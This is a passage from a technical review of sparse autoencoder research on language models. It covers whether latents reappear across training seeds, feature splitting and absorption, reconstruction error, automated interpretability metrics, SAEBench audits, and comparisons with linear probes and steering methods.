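Both latents of run A are close to latent 1 of run B, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.90, so the best-match average is 0.93. One-to-one matching lets only one of them pair with that latent. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives 0.95 and 0.20, an average of 0.58. Swapping the partners gives 0.30 and 0.90, an average of 0.60, so the algorithm chooses the swapped pairing. The best-match average is high even though run B has one latent where run A has two. It also depends on which run the matching starts from. Starting from run B, the best matches are 0.95 and 0.30, which average 0.63.

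In real dictionaries, the choice of rule matters less. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that most latents get the same partner under both rules. Best match also takes much less computation. For the 16.8 million latents in our budget, it needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of one dense multiplication over the whole training run, and the software can compute the cosines in blocks. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so it would need roughly 5 × 10²¹ steps.

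Many studies count a latent as matched if the cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15. But it is still loose, because directions 45 degrees apart pass it.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder rows and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

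The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training but fell when the dictionary had more latents or a larger k.

The unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which texts would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to see.

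Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may come partly from their shared starting weights.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They measure consistency as the average cosine after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M's residual stream. This average is closer to the 42% share than it sounds, because it would also be 0.80 if 70% of latents matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40. They also chose each SAE's settings to maximise agreement between three runs, so their figure is closer to a best case.

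Common latents matched much more closely across runs than rare ones. Latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

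Two runs can disagree even when their latents are close to the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the data had 80 features and the dictionary had 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several slightly different directions could represent the same feature, and each run learned a different selection of them.

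### Which latents come back

In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, k = 64 and a billion tokens. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of those runs, but few latents were close to that average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Their paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, calls the first group stable and the second unstable.

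Descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents. Unstable latents were also active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

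This can be reconciled with *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that the most important latents were the least reproducible, because the two results concern different groups of latents. In the affected models, most of the irreproducible latents among the most important belong to the roughly 1% that jointly reconstruct one dominant direction, and a random sample would contain few of them. Removing that direction before training raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs to between 73% and 99.5%. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between runs.

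The design of the SAE also affects whether two training runs find the same features. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |
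| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU SAEs had many latents that were almost never active, and these matched poorly between runs. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each team prevented rarely used latents.

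Ten times as much training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable share also showed no consistent trend with dictionary size. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Different directions in the same subspace

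Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents at least occupy the same part of the activation space in every run. They found that the subspace that best fits one run's unstable directions fits another run's almost as well. This suggests that the unstable latents from different runs often occupy the same region but divide it up differently.

A synthetic test shows how two runs can find different features. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always found the other 80. The runs also found much the same plane, but individual directions within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set a run finds.

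The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't fully support this explanation. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively use about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Two runs can share a subspace that large and still differ in most of what they represent within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that this explanation accounts for every unstable latent.

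### What happens when the dictionary grows

A second test of consistency is to change the number of latents. A larger dictionary often replaces the latents of a smaller one instead of keeping them and adding new ones, which suggests that latents are not the basic units of the subject model's representation. In an example of feature splitting from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a small dictionary had a latent for San Francisco, while a larger one had separate latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and the Golden Gate Bridge.

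In feature absorption, a latent for "lion" stops the more general latent for words starting with L from activating. This is harder to notice because the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the words it should. The "lion" latent's direction now includes the direction for "starts with L", much as the parent's direction ended up in the child's latent in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Training favors this because one fewer latent has to be active.

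In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use prefixes to show both problems. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. The table gives the share of inputs with each prefix that activated the latent for "starts with a".

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
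| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the general "a" direction. The "ab" latent, for example, was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent worked again.

Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They found that latents change with the size of the dictionary. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the directions of another SAE, and these could break its latents down into further parts. Anyone who lists a model's features by reading one dictionary therefore gets a list that depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

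Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in the same year, are designed to keep general latents intact. They order the latents and train several nested dictionaries together, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the first 16,000. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors. If "starts with L" is among the first 1,000 latents and "lion" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "lion" without the specific latent, so the general latent must stay active. This removes the reward for absorption. The full dictionary can reconstruct slightly worse because training no longer optimises it alone. The protection also fails when a general latent and a specific one fall in the same group, since every dictionary that contains the general latent then also contains the specific one.

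### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and also assume that at most K atoms are active on any input, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough that their strengths can be recovered from the activation.

From this they derive a "recovery principle". A dictionary too small to hold every atom, trained with the right sparsity, should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should add less common ones. By analogy, someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning could efficiently use one word for the combination, but separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be more useful once the two appeared apart often enough.

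The proof guarantees much less than the theory predicts. It covers atoms whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the number of latents. With α = 1.5, making the dictionary 32 times as large only about triples that number. Under Zipf's law, where α is 1, the formula gives no growth. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations and expect a stronger result to be provable.

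The theory makes three predictions about trained SAEs:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the latents for features common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should contain both general features and their specific cases.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Nemotron model.

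To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and from other sources. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median overlap for principal components was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar statistics across the collections don't fully explain the SAEs' overlap. The third prediction also held on three sets of labelled categories (prefixes, places and species), where the two largest sizes recovered every level of the hierarchy best.

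These results count against the view that larger dictionaries only split features into finer ones. They are less informative about the wide dictionaries used on language models. The two embedding models' activations have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents has at most a third more directions than dimensions. The persistence of those latents is only weak evidence about the other 127,000 in the largest dictionary, most of which would be rarer. An embedding also summarises a whole text instead of a single token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

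Differences in sparsity also complicate the prefix experiment, in which the small dictionaries had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the small dictionaries to match, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active latents. But in the GPT-2 experiments, raising k made TopK runs agree less with each other. Increasing k to prevent splitting could therefore make a dictionary depend more on its seed, and no experiment has yet shown whether one value of k avoids both problems in a language model.

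### Training for agreement

An ordinary SAE lets latents point in any direction, so one way to make runs agree is to restrict those directions. Thomas Fel and colleagues did this in 2025 with archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models. Each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This ties the dictionary to the data, which is the same in every run. Song and colleagues warn that the constraint may make the dictionary less expressive, because it excludes useful directions that aren't such averages.

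The averages also take memory. No team could store 40 billion weights per latent, one for each activation, so it would have to pick a smaller set of reference points. With 10,000 reference points, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would need 168 billion weights, about 2.4 times as many numbers as the directions themselves.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the SAE's one-step encoder causes part of the inconsistency, because training updates the dictionary using codes that are slightly wrong. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch it does the following:

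1. It finds the strengths for each activation with an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding.
2. It keeps the latents that are active and refits their strengths without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty when two latents active on the same input point in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two small language models, with three seeds for each setting. They measured agreement between dictionaries by cosine similarity and agreement between codes by the correlation of matched latents' strengths. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes, which is 18% and 36% higher than the average of the six alternatives. It scored 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best alternative on each measure. The improvement is therefore mainly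 in the codes, which fits the suspicion about the encoder. ConSDL also reproduced the overall arrangement of latents better. When Choi and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions on the vision model CLIP, the rank correlation between group sizes in different runs was 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs.

Near-duplicate latents can also inflate cosine scores. Without its penalty on similar latents, ConSDL's agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Copies offer more chances of a good match, so a consistency score means little without a count of duplicates.

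ConSDL takes more compute to train than an SAE. If the solver ran for 50 steps per activation and each step took about one dense multiplication, finding the codes alone would take ten times as much computation as a complete SAE training step. None of the dictionaries had more than 12,288 latents, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

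Gerasimov and colleagues tried a remedy that works with existing kinds of SAE. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. The extra compute goes to the additional runs. Because unstable latents activate less often on average, the selection probably also discards some latents for rare features.

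### Could both dictionaries be right?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. If so, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. In 2026, Usha Bhalla and colleagues made the related argument that a multi-dimensional concept can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect runs to differ on it.

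Hierarchies give a simple example. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is, and their directions, g for "dog" and a for "animal", are perpendicular unit vectors. An activation that contains both at strength 1 is a + g, which equals 2.5a + (g − 1.5a). A dictionary with the directions a and g − 1.5a can reconstruct every animal and every dog exactly. After rescaling to length 1, its two latents are active on the same inputs as latents with directions a and g. But the two "dog" directions have a cosine of only 0.55, so the usual test would count the "dog" latent as one that failed to reappear. Peng and colleagues use this ambiguity to explain why their theory for hierarchies predicts when latents are active but not their exact directions.

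The argument doesn't explain all of the evidence, though. Half of the latents on GPT-2 come back in nearly every run, which wouldn't happen if the activations allowed every division equally. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of those latents received high interpretability scores, but hardly any were stable. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something the model learned, and measuring it detects a failure that automatic descriptions miss.

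Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. If two runs divide the same plane differently, either dictionary should work equally well for steering the model within that plane or removing the plane. But a claim about a particular latent may not hold with a different seed. Claims that a feature is absent are the most vulnerable, because a team that finds no latent for deception in one dictionary might have found one in the next, and the first dictionary could still be accurate about everything it contains. Song and colleagues also object on practical grounds that even if a dictionary is only a convenient description, researchers who retrain it have to interpret the latents again unless they can match them to the old ones.

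Researchers don't know how much the features in the widest dictionaries differ between training runs. The comparisons above stop at 131,072 latents, less than 1% of the number in OpenAI's largest run. Testing a dictionary as large as OpenAI's directly would require a second full training run.

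## How much of the model do the recovered features explain?

Latents that reappear in every training run may still miss much of what the subject model computes. To find out how much, researchers run the model on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. They also test whether the latents are useful for tasks such as detecting a concept in text or steering the model's output.

### Running the model on reconstructions

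In the substitution test, researchers run the subject model on ordinary text but replace the activation x at one layer with its reconstruction x̂ before later layers use it. They then compare the model's prediction loss with its normal loss. Reconstruction error can't measure this change in loss, because the change depends on how much later layers use the missing part of the activation, as well as on the size of the error.

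A raw increase in loss is hard to judge, so most researchers report the loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

(H₀ − H₁)/(H₀ − H).

Here H is the model's normal loss, H₁ is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this scale, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Zeroing the residual stream, which is the baseline for the score, damages the predictions so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues, who reported both figures in 2024, consider compute the more natural scale.

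A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when its activations are replaced with zeros. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, which is 9% above normal. Early scaling laws for language models suggested that ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. By that rule, a 9% higher loss cancels the gain from nearly six times as much compute.

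The zero baseline also makes different sites hard to compare. Zeroing the output of one attention block usually raises the loss less than zeroing the whole residual stream, so the same increase in loss from reconstruction lowers the attention block's score more.

Researchers have mostly kept the zero baseline since then, including Dalili and Mahdavi in their 2026 comparison of SASA with standard SAEs. Scores on this scale don't show how large a cut in training compute would do the same damage to the model, so the 2024 result for GPT-4 is still the most informative figure for a very wide dictionary.

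The harm to the model's predictions also depends on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs harmed GPT-2's predictions less than other SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work found no such difference between SAE errors and changes in the direction from one real activation to another, probably because later layers respond much less to random directions than to those in which real activations differ.

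### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error e = x − x̂. For each of 329 SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites, they fitted a linear map from the activation x to e on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was even easier to predict. A linear function of x explained 80% to 95% of its variation in most layers, but less in the first and last few.

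If an SAE ignored one direction completely, its error along that direction would equal the activation's component there, so a linear map could predict it exactly from the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore take their result to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. They also checked whether the map was only correcting shrinkage, since the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. If it were, the cosine between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

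To see how the error changes with width, they compared SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token. The unexplained share of the variance followed

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction left about 0.122 of the variance unexplained at every width. Engels and colleagues call this remainder nonlinear error. The table uses their two fits to divide the unexplained variance into three parts.

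| Latents | Part that shrinks with width | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1 million | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| 16.8 million (extrapolated) | 1.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

They interpret the shrinking part of the error as features the dictionary has not yet learned. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes almost three quarters of this part but less than a third of the total error. The part that does not shrink resembles the constant term in OpenAI's scaling laws, and more latents would not remove it. Allowing more active latents per token reduces the nonlinear error but makes the codes longer.

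The nonlinear error stayed constant as the dictionaries grew in the middle layers of two models. In other layers it fell somewhat, so the extrapolation may be too pessimistic there. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a team can use a small dictionary to predict where a large one will fail.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error raised the subject model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one dictionary and found the nonlinear part somewhat harder to decompose. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and the descriptions of its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error may still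 contain some ordinary features.

When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with an iterative solver, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed. The amortisation gap therefore seems to explain little of what remains. Latents from the attention and MLP blocks just before the layer, and from the residual stream one layer earlier, could each predict 6% to 10% of the error. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for penalties other than sparsity, or adding a small dense channel beside the sparse code.

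All of these percentages measure variance. As with massive activations, a small share of the variance may contain much of the information about the text.

### How language models score latents

Even a perfect reconstruction would be of little use to a researcher who couldn't understand the latents. Researchers usually check whether latents are understandable with the kind of test that O'Neill and colleagues used on GPT-2, in which one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict which passages activate it. The automated interpretability score is usually the accuracy of these predictions.

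Usually, half of the test passages activate the latent and half don't, which makes a vague description look better than it is. Suppose a description leads the second model to recognise 95% of the activating passages and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Its accuracy on this test is 95%. But if the latent is active in only one ordinary passage in 10,000, in a million such passages the model would find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 50,000 others.

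Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well, although it also covers every other use of the word. They expect such failures to worsen in larger dictionaries, because their latents are rarer and more specific.

### The same scores from an untrained network

If these scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model.

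| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Before training | All weights, at their original starting values |
| Re-randomised | All weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

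For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens in a passage have been marked. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. On the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

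Explained variance and the cosine similarity between x and x̂ also did not reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. If an input is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sparse sum of different directions with the same strengths. An SAE can therefore recover patterns that were already in the text. Each token also still has its own fixed vector, so a latent can respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will be accurate. Scores drop sharply in the noise control, which removes this regularity.

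Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent in trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

They conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. But their measurements of token variety suggest that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the latents are unstable in an untrained GPT-2 also suggests this.

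### A benchmark and its audit

SAEBench was an attempt to evaluate SAEs with a broader set of scores instead of relying on one or two. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, then tested the SAEs on reconstruction, automated interpretability and six other measures.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents can classify text by a known concept, such as sentiment |
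| Absorption | How often a general latent fails because a specific one has replaced it |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers without changing the language its people speak |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
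| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

The rankings depended on the test. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries, up to 65,000 latents, scored better on reconstruction and interpretability but, for most designs, worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, which spreads a concept over more latents than the test removes. All the dictionaries were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones may also have been further from convergence.

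In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then audited the benchmark, which he had helped to create. He evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the results had to come from the tests. The table gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that would be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
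|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP score in the last row is barely larger than its margin of error. A more serious problem is that, with 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, as if training made it worse. On synthetic data with known features, better SAEs got lower SCR scores when the test removed many latents. Chanin advises against using either test.

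His audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the tests they did well on. Their results on absorption are unaffected, since he did not audit that test. He also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. The benchmark can therefore detect large differences between designs, but a small improvement reported from one run may be due to chance.

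### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data that contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

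With a realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without recovering most of the features.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B under three restrictions:

- The decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
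- The decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- The encoder rows stay at their random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for RAVEL. They conclude that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

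The closest matches mostly come from the SAEs whose decoder directions could move a little, and these SAEs are not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start. The encoders of these SAEs were also trained. When the decoder directions were fixed, the explained variance of a JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and BatchTopK's RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

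The result is most damaging for sparse probing, where a BatchTopK SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The test, which used five datasets, is also imprecise. Chanin estimates that a single run cannot reliably detect a gap of 0.03.

### Linear probes as a rival

A researcher can detect a known concept without a dictionary, usually by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on activations from labelled examples. Latents contain no information beyond what is already in the activations, so they can help only by presenting it in a more convenient form. This should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

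In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted. They compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes under four difficult conditions:

- few labelled examples
- very unequal class sizes
- wrong labels
- test data that differed from the training data

SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset did not consistently improve results. The SAE latents helped reveal mislabelled data and spurious correlations, though simple methods without an SAE could do the same.

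Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year on a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from the training data. Probes on a few SAE latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds of requests. Training the SAE on chat data closed only part of the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, although it released Gemma Scope 2 later in the year.

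Karvonen and colleagues find that latents beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which reach an accuracy of only 0.65 on their probing test. This supports the claim that latents are better units than coordinates, but it doesn't make them competitive with a probe that can use all the coordinates at once.

### Steering

A researcher can also change what a model writes by fixing a latent's strength at a high value while the model generates text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They used GPT-4o mini to help produce 144 labelled examples per concept for the methods that need them.

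A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. This prevents a method from doing well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

Prompting, which instructs the model to include the concept, did best, followed by finetuning. SAEs also did worse than the difference in means. This method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, then adds the result to the model's activations. When Wu and colleagues tested how well the methods detect concepts, the difference in means was among the best and SAEs were again not competitive.

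Those results partly reflect how well the descriptions match the latents. If a latent's description is wrong, steering with that latent will fail to produce the described concept, even if it reliably produces something else. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore chose descriptions differently. They took posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball" on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one for all.

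With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen, who call their work a partial rebuttal, add that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

The rebuttal shows that some latents steer well, which AxBench had left in doubt. But its method removes latents that seem unlikely to steer and then keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so it doesn't show that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user has in mind. The method also needs labelled text, and someone who has that could use the difference in means instead.

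### Finding concepts that no one has listed

All of these comparisons begin with a concept that someone has already named. In 2025 Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued that this is the wrong test, because SAEs are a poor way to act on known concepts but a good way to discover unknown ones. They argued that this distinction explains why some studies found SAEs useful and others did not.

AxBench offers some support for this view. Its labelled examples cost less than a cent per concept, so an SAE adds little once a researcher can say what to look for. But the benchmark took its list of concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, and the supervised methods needed that list before they could learn a direction for each concept.

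More direct evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues published the same year. It looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which headlines people click on. An SAE trained on text embeddings supplies candidate latents, a statistical step keeps those that predict the outcome, and a language model describes them. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives and used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models. The comparison is a fair test of discovery because no one supplied the concepts. However, it concerns patterns in texts and doesn't show that the latents explain how a language model computes its answers.

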